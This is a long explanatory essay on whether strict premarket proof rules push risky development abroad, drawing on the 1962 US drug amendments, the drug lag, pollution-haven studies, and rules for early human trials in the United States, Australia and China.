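# Did strict premarket proof rules push risky development to countries with laxer rules?

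## How a demand for proof could move risky work abroad

A premarket proof rule bars a product or an experiment until its developer has given an authority adequate evidence that it is safe, and sometimes that it is beneficial. A drug company, for example, has to run trials, submit the results to a regulator and wait for permission before it can sell a new drug. Since 1962, United States law has required proof that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. Governments apply similar rules to pesticides, food additives, many medical devices and genetically modified crops, and some proposals would extend them to the most capable AI systems.

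Critics object that strict premarket proof rules move danger abroad more than they reduce it. A developer who faces years of testing at home can go to a country with laxer requirements. The strict country then loses the work and gets the product late, and any accidents happen abroad. This objection may hold for only some rules, depending largely on what the rule applies to.

### Who has to prove what

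The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes prior approval as a reversal of the burden of proof. The law treats a product as dangerous until the business that wants to sell it has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Until then, the authorities may not permit its use, except for testing. Where no approval procedure exists, a consumer, an association or a public body has to show that the product is dangerous. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's official law site, describes this as the normal rule in Europe, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

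The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Such a product stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, but stays on the market if the public must prove it harmful. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 on genetically modified food and feed* (2003) puts the burden on the developer. No modified food is authorised unless the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that it has no adverse effects on health or the environment.

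Liability after harm lets a developer sell a product at once but makes it pay later if a court finds that the product injured someone. The injured person therefore has to provide the evidence. A country can require proof before sale and also impose liability afterwards. Under the same European Union regulation, an authorisation does not reduce a food company's civil or criminal liability.

A ban differs from a proof rule because a developer cannot lift it by presenting evidence. In practice, a standard of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A funding limit is weaker than either because the government declines to pay for certain work but still allows private funding.

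These differences affect who has a reason to leave. A ban leaves a determined researcher no legal way to continue at home, while a funding limit may only push the work into a private laboratory in the same country. Under a proof rule, the developer weighs the cost of producing the evidence against the cost of moving and perhaps losing the home market.

### What can move

Displacement means that a rule causes work, testing, first sale or customers to move to another jurisdiction. Research moves when scientists or laboratories relocate. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024), a study of gene editing and national regulation, mentions South Korean cloning researchers who moved their laboratories to the United States, China, Qatar and elsewhere after their government tightened its rules. Testing can move while the laboratory stays where it is. According to the same study,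 several clinical trials in genetics went to Europe and South America in the 1970s to avoid American requirements.

The first sale moves abroad when a company launches its product in another country and brings it to the strict country later, or never. For drugs, the delay between availability in one country and in another is called a drug lag. Patients or users can also travel to the product. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite a clinic in Ukraine that draws patients from the United States, Israel and Spain. US-based scientists had taken embryo work there, among other places.

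Each kind of move puts the risk on different people. When testing moves abroad, foreign volunteers take the risk of the first doses. When a product is first sold abroad, foreign customers become the early users, and patients in the strict country eventually get a product with a track record. When patients travel abroad, the strict country's own citizens take the risk the rule was meant to keep from them.

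O'Brien-Udry and Pratt argue that a new technology causes relocation when it promises large enough rewards, national rules differ, and people and firms are free to move. Heavy equipment can keep a firm from moving, as can state controls on technology with military uses.

### Rules on activities and rules on markets

An activity rule governs what people may do in a territory, such as run an experiment, plant a field trial (an outdoor test of a modified organism under set conditions) or train an AI model. A market-access rule governs what people may sell or use in a territory, wherever it was made.

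The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), on the release of genetically modified organisms, contains both an activity rule and a market-access rule. The European Parliament explains in a summary that one part of the directive covers releases for purposes other than sale and a second part covers sale, each with its own procedure. For example, a seed company with a new maize needs consent to plant a trial plot in Spain, but it can plant the plot in Argentina, where the European rule on trials has no force. If it later wants to sell the grain to European mills, it needs European approval whether the harvest came from Spain or Argentina, because, as the European Union states in the directive's preamble, placing on the market also covers import. Moving the trial therefore frees the company from the activity rule but not from the market-access rule, because its buyers are still in Europe.

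Developers can also avoid market-access rules by giving up the market, and how much they lose depends on the market's size and on the product. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, notes in *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets, the EU will only have itself to blame* that exporters of goods can try to divert them to other countries if European rules are too onerous. A digital service often reaches users worldwide already, and serving one more costs almost nothing, so a provider that leaves Europe loses revenue it can't recover by diverting sales elsewhere.

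Testing can also move abroad while a strict market-access rule stays in place. A developer runs its trials wherever they are quick and cheap, then submits the results to the strict authority, which may accept them. The product must still meet that authority's standard, but different people take part in the trials, under different safeguards.

### How to tell whether a rule moved anything

The simplest evidence is a comparison of activity abroad before and after the rule took effect. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, provides an unusually clear case from outside medicine. Early in 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. The new limit mainly affected plants that recycle lead-acid batteries. American exports of used batteries to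 Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008 but had quadrupled by the end of 2014.

The timing is suggestive, but Mexican industry might have been booming for other reasons, so researchers need a similar group that the rule did not affect for comparison. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew 62% between 2003 and 2008 and 243% between 2008 and 2013. At other plants in the same broad sector, it grew 78% in the first period and fell 2% in the second, so a general boom cannot explain the recyclers' faster growth.

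Tanaka and colleagues used the same logic to look for harm, comparing births within two miles of the Mexican recycling plants with births two to four miles away. The share of babies with low birthweight, initially 9.5%, rose about 2 percentage points more near the plants than farther away. The effect was concentrated among mothers using the health ministry's hospitals, who tend to be poorer.

It is seldom clear whether regulation pushed a drug or an experiment abroad, because many other things affect where they go. A company may run a trial abroad because nurses and hospital beds cost less there, or launch a drug first in the country with the most patients or the highest prices. It will test a malaria drug where there is malaria, whatever the rules at home. Any of these reasons can produce the same geographic pattern as moving to avoid regulation.

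One way to rule out such causes is to check for the same movement where the rule could not have caused it. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt examined whether gene researchers shifted towards permissive countries after 2012, when the cheap and precise editing method CRISPR appeared. They compared 39 countries and allowed for differences in income, research spending and leading universities. They repeated the analysis for scientists in an unrelated field and found no comparable shift. If those scientists had moved the same way, the general attractions of the permissive countries would have been the likelier explanation.

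Displacement is also hard to measure because governments set rules partly in response to how industries are doing. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, review decades of research on trade and pollution and explain why early studies found little sign of displacement, and sometimes found that strict countries exported more. A government may regulate an industry lightly because it is already struggling against imports. It may regulate a booming industry more strictly because its emissions are growing, while its exports are also rising. Either pattern hides displacement in a simple comparison of strict and lax countries. The same problem arises in medicine, because a country with a strong drug industry may well have both a demanding regulator and many new drugs.

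### Moved or stopped

Suppose the number of projects in a country falls by forty after it adopts a strict rule. Some may have moved abroad, and others may have been abandoned everywhere. Domestic figures can't distinguish between the two, so a count from abroad is needed. Trade statistics provided such a count for batteries, but a drug that a company dropped at an early stage, or never began developing, may leave no public trace in any country. Growth abroad doesn't settle the question either, because some of the new projects there would have started anyway.

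Critics of strict proof rules say that they stop innovation and also that they push it abroad. Both can be true of an industry, but not of the same project. A project that moved could still produce benefits, though it may be riskier in its new location, whereas stopping a project everywhere eliminated both its risks and any good it would have done.

### A yardstick from polluting industries

For decades, economists have studied the related question of whether factories relocate to escape environmental rules. Copeland and colleagues separate two claims that people often confuse. The "pollution haven effect" is that stricter rules reduce a country's exports of dirty goods, or raise its imports of them, by some amount. The "pollution haven hypothesis" is the much stronger claim that freer trade will concentrate dirty industry in countries with weak rules. Their review finds good recent evidence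 for the effect but little for the hypothesis.

The estimated effects vary a lot. In one cited study, changing regulatory costs explain about 10% of the change in US trade flows with Canada and Mexico. In another, tougher Canadian air standards cut the export revenues of the average continuing exporter by about 20%. Several studies of the European Union's carbon market found little effect on trade, or no large one, though mostly in years when permits were cheap. Perhaps the most useful figures are for American manufacturing between 1987 and 2001, when output grew 24% while air pollution fell about 25%. Imports account for about 4 of the 49 percentage points between those figures, and most of the rest came from lower emissions within each industry.

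Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) finds short-run losses of trade, jobs and plants, especially in some energy-intensive and polluting sectors, but these losses are small compared with general trends in production. *Do environmental policies affect global value chains* (2016), an OECD paper, reports effects notably smaller than those of trade liberalisation. The battery case is an exception. Tanaka and colleagues use it to challenge the view that displacement is small and harmless, but they acknowledge that direct evidence of dirty production moving from rich countries to poor ones remains limited.

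So a reasonable starting guess is that a strict rule moves some work abroad but seldom most of it, with occasional sharp exceptions. Pollution limits are only a rough comparison. They are activity rules, and a factory that leaves can usually keep selling to the country it left, which should make them easier to escape than a market-access rule. But a smelter is much harder to move than a scientist or a clinical trial.

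### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how a premarket proof rule could affect both where projects go and how safe they are. A country has 100 risky projects, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident, so the expected number of accidents is 2. The government then introduces the rule. Sixty projects stay and comply, which halves their risk to 1%. Fifteen move to a laxer country, where the risk is 4%. The other 25 stop.

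| | Projects | Risk per project | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| After: stay and comply | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| After: move abroad | 15 | 4% | 0.6 |
| After: stop | 25 | none | 0 |
| After: total | 100 | | 1.2 |

Expected accidents fall by 40%, even though every project that moved became twice as dangerous. But half of the remaining accidents now happen abroad, to people the home government does not answer to.

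The 60 projects at home produce 0.6 accidents, so the 15 abroad would have to produce 1.4 to bring the total back to the original 2 and erase the gain. Each project abroad would then have a risk of 1.4 ÷ 15, or about 9.3%, more than four times the risk before the rule.

The result depends on how many projects stop instead of moving. If the 25 projects that stopped had moved as well, 40 projects would be running abroad, each with a 4% risk of an accident. The expected number of accidents would be 1.6 abroad and 2.2 in total, slightly more than before the rule, and the break-even risk abroad would drop from 9.3% to 3.5%. Judging a rule therefore requires knowing how many projects moved, how many stopped, and how much more dangerous the work that moved became.

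The arithmetic counts only accidents, treats them all as equally bad, and leaves out the benefits lost when projects are delayed or abandoned. If one of the 25 abandoned projects would have become a life-saving drug, the table counts its loss as a gain in safety. A two-year delay to the 60 projects that complied does not appear in the table.

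## New drugs in the United States after 1962

Congress sharply tightened American drug law in 1962. By the early 1970s, American companies were testing and launching drugs abroad that they would once have started at home, and they were developing far fewer new drugs overall. Economists, doctors and regulators have disagreed ever since about how much of this the law caused.

### Thalidomide and the new law

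In 1938, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. It acted because about 100 people had died from a medicine whose maker had dissolved it in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. Under this law, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA decided within 60 days that the company had not shown it was safe (Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues, 1978, *Pharmaceutical Innovation*).

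Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that never went on sale in the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, almost all of them in Europe. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative*, a review of drug development policy, describes how news reports about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who helped keep the drug off the American market, stirred up public support for stricter regulation. Its distributor had still sent it to more than 1,200 American doctors as an experimental product, which the rules of the time allowed, according to the National Academies' *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*, part of a 1983 study of why American drug companies were losing ground.

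Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. A manufacturer now had to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. Before testing a drug in people, it had to send the FDA its animal results and trial plan, and the agency could forbid or halt the trials. New drugs were no longer approved by default, so nobody could sell one until the FDA approved it.

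These requirements were only loosely related to the thalidomide disaster. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that they would not have prevented another one. Thalidomide was an effective sedative but a dangerous one, and the old safety rule had already kept it off the American market. The controls on human testing were more relevant, since they covered the kind of experimental use that had reached those 1,200 doctors. But the FDA had issued similar controls under its existing powers in August 1962, before Congress passed the amendments. Some of the tightening would therefore have happened without a new law, and studies of "the 1962 amendments" in fact cover everything the FDA did differently afterwards.

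The amendments combined a stricter market-access rule with a new activity rule. A company that wanted American customers, the largest group of drug buyers in the world, had to prove effectiveness, but it could avoid the controls on early human testing by running its first trials elsewhere. Saving time was a good reason to do so. In the late 1950s, the FDA took about seven months on average to review a marketing application. In 1973 and 1974, human testing and review together took an average of 62 months for a successful drug.

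### Testing and launches abroad

A University of Rochester research group led by the clinical pharmacologists Louis Lasagna and William Wardell asked nearly every drug company operating in the United States which compounds it had taken into human testing since 1963. The survey covered 1,103 new chemical entities, which here means compounds with a molecular structure that nobody had tested in people before. American-owned firms accounted for 859 of them, and for those firms the group counted first tests anywhere in the world. Their count therefore includes drugs whose first human tests moved abroad, but not drugs abandoned before human testing.

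From 1963 to 1969, American firms ran the first human test abroad for an average of 8% of their compounds. The share reached 34% in 1973 and 31% in 1974, and was 47% in 1975, based on incomplete figures. In 1973, the four largest firms tested half of their compounds abroad first.

Although first tests moved abroad, later development work often returned to the United States, and few of these compounds left the American system for good. Wardell, Hassar and Anavekar (1978), in *The rate of development of new drugs in the United States*, report that companies had applied to the FDA for permission to test 1,029 of the 1,103 compounds. Even if all of the remaining 74 belonged to American-owned firms, applications would have covered more than 90% of those firms' compounds by the time of the survey.

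Companies also had a reason to stay, because the FDA traditionally refused to accept foreign trials as its main evidence, so a firm that tested abroad would have to repeat the work. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), explain why testing abroad could still be worthwhile. Fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human testing reached the market. A company could test many compounds abroad, drop the failures there and repeat the trials in the United States only for the few worth submitting.

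Research spending moved abroad much less than first tests did. Grabowski reports in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that American firms spent 5% of their research budgets abroad in 1961, 8.3% in 1971 and 15.4% in 1974. A first trial involves a small number of healthy volunteers and costs little compared with the laboratory work before it and the large trials after it. The Rochester group's surveys counted compounds and did not record injuries, so they cannot show whether foreign volunteers were harmed more than American volunteers would have been.

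By the early 1970s, drugs discovered in American laboratories had become less likely to go on sale in the United States before Britain. Grabowski and Vernon found that two-thirds of the 57 such drugs introduced in Britain between 1960 and 1962 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of the 28 introduced in Britain between 1972 and 1974, only 8 had. Another 6 reached the United States after Britain, and 12 were still not on sale in the United States at the time of the study.

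American law also pushed companies abroad by barring them from exporting a drug that the FDA had not approved. The ban applied even if the importing country had approved the drug, with an exception for shipments to researchers. A firm that wanted to sell in Britain while it waited for the FDA had to manufacture the drug outside the United States. The rule was meant to protect American patients, but it gave them no extra protection and restricted what American factories could make. It didn't keep the drugs from foreign patients, since firms made them abroad. Congress did not relax the ban until the 1980s.

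The ban does not explain all of the foreign plants. Grabowski notes that American drug companies, like multinationals in other industries, had begun to replace exports with foreign production before 1962, partly because of tariffs, taxes and licensing rules in the countries where they sold.

### Rival causes

The National Academies' panel considered other possible reasons why the American industry was losing ground to Europe and Japan. Wages did not explain it, because American labour costs had not risen faster than foreign ones after adjusting for exchange rates. A shortage of research did not explain it either, because the federal government spent about as much on health research as all other sources in the Western developed countries combined.

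Foreign demand was a more plausible explanation. Between 1965 and 1975, drug sales grew by about 9% a year in the United States, 17% in Japan and 18% in West Germany. American companies were also losing ground in many other industries as Europe and Japan recovered from the war. Among the world's major drug companies, the American share of sales fell from 61% in 1959 to 35% in 1978. In chemicals, which had no equivalent of the 1962 amendments, it fell from 66% to 32%.

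Foreign governments also pushed companies to move work to their countries. In practice, France admitted a drug only if the company had produced and clinically tested it in France. Britain based its permitted drug prices on costs, and in the mid-1970s it counted research spending only if the research took place in Britain. Price regulators on the Continent had several times pressed American firms to build plants there. Companies may therefore have moved trials or factories to Europe in those years as much to satisfy European governments as to avoid American rules.

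These general causes explained the decline in research less well than the rest of the decline. In the National Academies' *Competitive Position of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*, another part of the same study, the panel estimated that the share of world drug research located in the United States fell from about two-thirds in the early 1960s to about one-third around 1980. No related industry showed a comparable drop. The panel concluded by elimination that government policy was to blame, including both American policies that discouraged drug research and foreign policies that encouraged it. It could not determine how much each policy mattered, and warned that measuring this "may never be feasible".

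Much of that loss of share came from faster growth abroad rather than displacement. Research spending in the United States kept growing during the 1970s, but spending elsewhere grew faster, mostly because foreign firms expanded in their own countries. American companies' research abroad stayed at roughly 6% of the world total between 1973 and 1978, a share that should have risen if they had been moving their laboratories out on a large scale.

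Sweden's record also counts against a simple link between slow approval and research moving abroad. A 1980 report by Congress's audit office put the average time from application to approval at 5 months in Britain, 23 in the United States and 28 in Sweden. Yet Swedish spending on drug research had grown by about 14% a year between 1969 and 1972, against 4% to 8% in the United States. Industry described Sweden's regulators as easier to talk to, and a committee of outside experts made the approval decisions.

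### Drugs that nobody tested

The shift of drug development abroad is more visible than the decline in new drugs, but it was probably the smaller effect. May, Wardell and Lasagna (1983), in *New drug development during and after a period of regulatory change*, surveyed nine major American companies. The number of new chemical entities entering human testing fell from 89 a year in 1958–1962, before the amendments, to 35 a year in 1963–1972.

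Foreign testing could explain only part of that fall, even if the nine-firm count left out foreign tests entirely. The larger Rochester survey found a foreign share of 8% for most of the period. At that share, 35 American tests a year would imply about 38 worldwide, so about 3 of the 54 compounds missing each year would have moved abroad. At the 1973 share of 34%, a less realistic and extreme assumption, there would have been 53 tests worldwide. In that case, 18 of the missing compounds would have moved abroad and 36 would not have been tested anywhere.

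The decline continued into the late 1970s. In *New drug development by United States pharmaceutical firms*, Wardell, May and Trimble (1982) found that 39 American-owned companies together took an average of 26 of their own compounds a year into human testing between 1977 and 1979, about half the rate of the previous decade.

The FDA seldom stopped these drugs directly. Companies submitted only about one in eight of the compounds they tested for marketing approval, and the FDA approved 88% of those submissions within the period the Rochester group studied. Companies made nearly all of the decisions to stop, some after disappointing results and others probably because of the cost of continuing. American drug patents more than doubled between 1963 and 1977, while applications to begin human testing fell slightly. The National Academies' panel concluded that laboratories were still inventing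 compounds but that expensive testing had made firms choosier about which ones to pursue.

A firm's ability to move development abroad also depended on its size. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 firms launched at least one new chemical entity in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 23 did between 1967 and 1971. Over the same years, the four largest companies' share of new drugs, weighted by early sales, rose from 24% to 49%. The leading innovators each had plants in at least eight foreign countries, so they could test and sell drugs abroad while the FDA considered an application. A small firm without foreign operations could license its drug to another company or give up. New drugs in Britain were becoming less concentrated in the largest firms during this period, which makes a general rise in research costs a weaker explanation for the American trend.

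FDA officials instead said that new drugs had declined because chemists had used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. They said that new drugs were becoming rarer in Britain, France and West Germany too. They added that the number of important drugs had held steady and that most of the missing ones had little value.

The first claim has some merit, but Grabowski points out two weaknesses. European countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide, so they do not show what would have happened without stricter regulation. And because the American market was so large, a rule that made it costlier to enter would discourage drug development everywhere. To separate the two explanations, Grabowski, Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. Research became less productive in both countries, which fits the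 FDA's account, but the decline was steeper in the United States. They estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug.

The claim about important drugs is harder to settle, because the FDA's assessments disagreed. For drugs introduced in 1959, one FDA review listed 21 important advances and another listed 4. Prescription data suggest that introductions of useful drugs fell along with those of useless ones. If only trivial drugs had been lost, the average new drug's share of prescriptions should have risen, but it stayed at about a tenth of one per cent.

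### The drug lag

Wardell and Lasagna compared new drugs in Britain and the United States to find out how the delays affected patients. The comparison covered 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine from 1962 to 1971. Britain was a convenient comparison because it had similar medical standards and a strong drug industry. It also reviewed the safety of new drugs, at first through a voluntary scheme with almost complete compliance, but it did not formally require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

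| By the end of 1971 | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in both countries, at different dates | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| On sale in one country only | 77 drugs | 21 drugs |

The other 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Britain was well ahead in treatments for the heart, lungs and digestive system, and the two countries were about level in cancer drugs. The United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, a major tuberculosis drug, and the fifty-sixth to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks. Propranolol was on the American market, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975.

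Wardell and Lasagna also tried to estimate deaths, because a count of drugs doesn't measure how much each one mattered. From 1966 Britain had nitrazepam, a sleeping pill much safer in overdose than the barbiturates Americans were taking. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental sedative poisoning in the five years before the United States approved a comparable pill. Judging by how quickly doctors in New Zealand had switched, about a third of those deaths, roughly 1,200, were avoidable.

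That estimate is uncertain because it assumes that American doctors would have changed their habits as readily as doctors in New Zealand, where the national poisons centre had recommended the switch. American doctors could also already prescribe related drugs such as diazepam, though these were not officially approved for sleep, so prescribing habits and legal caution were partly to blame. It is still true that nobody had been counting the people who died because a useful drug was not on sale.

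The gap between Britain and the United States narrowed for a while. Of 82 drugs that first appeared in either country between 1972 and 1976, 29% reached both, and Britain got 2.4 times as many of those first as the United States did. The most important therapeutic differences had also shrunk. Lasagna and colleagues credit better American trials and more realistic regulation, more cautious practice in Britain, and foreign companies that had learned to enter the American market more efficiently. But a gap remained. *Rx* (1979), the Rochester team's article in the magazine *Regulation*, reports that three to four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States for the whole period from 1962 to March 1979.

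These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the law. A British company may launch at home first because it knows the market, and a country that already has a good treatment may have little need for a new one. The two Rochester researchers also openly criticized the FDA's approach. Their case is strongest where a drug was clearly useful, as rifampin was, and where dozens of countries had approved it years earlier.

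### Did patients lose overall?

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to estimate the amendments' effects in money. He used consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they actually paid. Buyers lose that surplus if a useful drug never appears, but if the law keeps a useless drug off the market, they save the money they would have spent before learning that it didn't work.

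Peltzman estimated both amounts from drug sales before and after 1962. To estimate how many of the older drugs were ineffective, he tracked their sales as doctors gained experience with them, reasoning that a drug that doesn't work should lose market share. By this test and by medical experts' ratings, at most about 10% of new drugs before the amendments were ineffective, and the proportion hardly changed afterwards.

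Peltzman estimated that the missing drugs cost patients $300–400 million a year. Weaker competition raised the prices of existing drugs, which cost patients another $50 million, while avoiding ineffective drugs saved them less than $100 million. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, around 6% of all drug spending. Peltzman concluded that patients would be better off under the pre-1962 law.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected to how Peltzman inferred learning from total sales. When a drug's effectiveness is uncertain, some doctors prescribe it too freely at first and others are too cautious. Proof of effectiveness could persuade the cautious ones to use a good drug sooner, a benefit that Peltzman's method would miss. Peltzman accepted the point in principle but thought it did not change the answer.

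An earlier study by James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the amendments brought consumers far more benefit than cost. The two economists agreed fairly closely on how common ineffective drugs had been. They differed mainly because Jondrow left out the value of drugs that never appeared, which was by far the largest cost in Peltzman's calculation. Grabowski, who reviewed the dispute, thought the answer depended on how much of the fall in new drugs the law had caused. If most of the fall came from a shortage of good research ideas, most of the loss Peltzman estimated disappears.

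That seems right, and the cost comparison with Britain suggests that regulation probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all of it. Peltzman's estimate of the gains from keeping out ineffective or hastily marketed drugs was also limited to the few years he studied. A disaster on the scale of thalidomide may not occur in any given decade, so a short record can easily understate the value of a safety rule.

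### Which country withdrew more drugs

Wardell and Lasagna doubted that the FDA's caution had reduced the number of dangerous drugs on the American market. They accepted that each country had gained in some ways, but judged that the drugs Britain approved earlier had done little harm there compared with the harm older medicines were already doing.

Later evidence is less favorable to that view. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, found that Britain withdrew more than twice as many new prescription drugs for safety reasons as the United States between 1971 and 1992. They used interviews and regulatory records that had never been open to outsiders, and tested five possible explanations. Britain may have approved more drugs, or companies may have sent their less safe products there first. British regulators may have been better at detecting problems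 after launch. American regulators may have learned from accidents abroad during their slower reviews, or they may have set a higher standard that kept dangerous drugs off the market.

Abraham and Davis concluded that stricter American review was the main reason. Their first alternative was that Britain approved more drugs, which would lead to more withdrawals even if its regulators were equally careful. The Rochester counts allow a rough check. In the areas compared for 1962–1971, Britain gained 159 new drugs and the United States 103. For 1972–1976, the reported percentages work out at about 66 and 40. Britain therefore had roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as many new drugs, which would explain much of the difference in withdrawals but not all of it. However, these counts stop in 1976, while the withdrawals run to 1992.

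The delay meant that Americans got rifampin and safer sleeping pills years after Britons did, but also that they took fewer drugs that turned out to be dangerous. Some of the FDA's advantage may have depended on other countries approving drugs first. A regulator that waits can use reports of harm from those countries, but this would not work if every country waited.

Abraham and Davis inferred that faster reviews since the early 1990s were probably making drugs less safe. The later American record is mixed. Companies withdrew about 1.5 drugs a year for safety reasons from 1993 into the following decade, with no upward trend. But when a drug reached Americans early, many of them could now be exposed to harms the trials had missed. According to an analysis hosted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, nearly 20 million Americans had taken at least one of five drugs withdrawn between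 September 1997 and September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years. Seven drugs approved after 1993 and later withdrawn may have contributed to 1,002 reported deaths.

### How the lag closed

The United States caught up without repealing the effectiveness requirement, although Peltzman's conclusion implied that Congress should repeal it. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of why drug candidates fail, describes later laws and guidance that made some of the standards stricter. The change was mostly in how the FDA did its work.

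The FDA began to use outside experts more often in the 1970s. In 1975, it issued regulations setting conditions for accepting foreign trial results, so that companies would not have to repeat sound research. But five years later, companies were still telling government auditors that the FDA wanted American studies as its main evidence. As the agency accepted more foreign results, companies that tested abroad had less work to repeat for American approval. Companies still run many early trials in other countries.

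User fees made a bigger difference to review times. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies that applied for approval and spend the money on more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Figures in *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics*, which covers other drugs as well as antibiotics, work out to about 23 approvals a year from 1980 until the fee law and about 35 a year in the five years after it. Some of that rise probably came from the FDA clearing a backlog. The average then fell to about 28 for a decade and a half before rising to about 53 between late 2016 and 2021. By the 2000s, most new drugs reached American patients before European ones.

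Drug research also shifted towards the United States. In the early 1970s, companies in the European Economic Community together spent considerably more on drug research than companies in the United States. By the early 2000s, the United States was the leading location for drug research, and European governments worried about losing theirs. This shift should not have happened if strict proof rules mainly determined where drug research takes place.

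European price controls are the usual alternative explanation. European governments pay for most medicines and hold their prices down, while American companies have been much freer to set their own. The economists Abdulkadir Civan and Michael Maloney found that companies have more drugs in development for diseases whose existing treatments are expensive. High American prices therefore probably drew investment towards drugs that Americans would buy.

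It is less clear that price controls determined where companies put their laboratories, since a Swiss company can do its research in Basel and still charge American prices in Boston. European governments also controlled prices during the 1960s and 1970s, when their drug industries were gaining on the American one, and Britain used its price rules to attract research. Price controls may have mattered more once drugs became costlier to develop and firms depended more heavily on American sales. American spending on basic medical research must also have helped draw research to the United States, as did the growth of biotechnology companies around American universities. But federal health research was already enormous in 1972, when the country's share of drug research was falling, so this spending can't be the whole explanation either.

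## Early human trials in Australia and China

The first human trial of a new drug, usually called a Phase I trial, is the easiest part of drug development to move abroad because it needs only a few dozen volunteers, a clinic and a small batch of the drug. Large American companies were already running many of these trials abroad in the 1970s. Small companies with no sales now develop most new drugs, and they have even more reason to hurry.

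*Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for faster trials, reports that a typical biotechnology company has about two years of cash and spends roughly $2 million a month. Companies' valuations rise by 87% on average when they reach human testing, so a firm that gets there sooner can raise money before its cash runs out. Later trials are harder to move because they need far more patients, spread over many hospitals.

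### Getting to the first dose

In the United States, a developer manufactures the drug to a documented standard and tests it in animals, traditionally in two species. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application containing the manufacturing records, the animal results and the trial plan. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the trial, and each hospital negotiates its own contract with the developer.

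The 30-day review is a small part of the wait. IFP estimates from industry interviews that a drug takes about 26.5 months from selection to first dose in the United States and 19 months in Australia. Manufacturing work accounts for most of the difference. The FDA formally allows lighter manufacturing standards for Phase I, but its guidance is vague and a hold can delay a company by months, so companies submit more than they need to. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services' plan for keeping early trials in the country, reports that some companies submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, although the FDA asks only for enough to cover the trial.

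In Australia, most developers use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme. They give the trial plan and a summary of what is known about the drug to a human research ethics committee, which judges the science as well as the ethics. They then notify the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), through an online form. In its handbook, the TGA explains that it does not evaluate any trial data at this point, though it may ask for documents later, for example about a first-in-human trial. The committee and the hospital, rather than the TGA, must be satisfied that the trial is acceptable before the first dose. Australia also exempts Phase I drugs from the manufacturing code that applies to commercial products.

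Riskier treatments usually go through a separate approval scheme, in which the TGA reviews safety data before the trial starts. The TGA recommends this scheme for novel treatments, such as gene therapies, when little is known about their safety. It requires the scheme for the highest-risk products made from human cells or tissues, unless earlier clinical use supports their safety or a comparable foreign regulator has approved an equivalent trial. Australia's lighter rules therefore rely partly on reviews by stricter foreign regulators.

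China has two main routes to a human trial. A company that wants to sell a drug applies to the national drug regulator, whose Center for Drug Evaluation reviews the trial application, according to ClinRegs, a US government database of trial rules. Hospital doctors can instead run an investigator-initiated trial, a common route for cell and gene therapies. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026, sets national rules for many of these studies. It requires laboratory and animal studies to show first that the treatment is safe and effective. A top-grade hospital may then begin the study without government approval once its academic and ethics committees have approved it. The health ministry can have experts evaluate the study later, and can suspend or end it.

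| | United States | Australia, notification scheme | China, hospital-run study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the trial first | FDA and an ethics board | Ethics committee | Hospital's academic and ethics committees |
| What the national authority receives | Application of hundreds or thousands of pages | Short online form | Trial plan, laboratory and animal reports, risk plan, committee opinions and proof of funding |
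| When it receives this | At least 30 days before the trial | Before the drug is supplied | Within five working days of committee approval |
| Typical further delay | About 6 months for ethics review and contracts (IFP), or up to 13 (HHS) | 6 to 12 weeks to prepare sites (HHS) | Varies by hospital |

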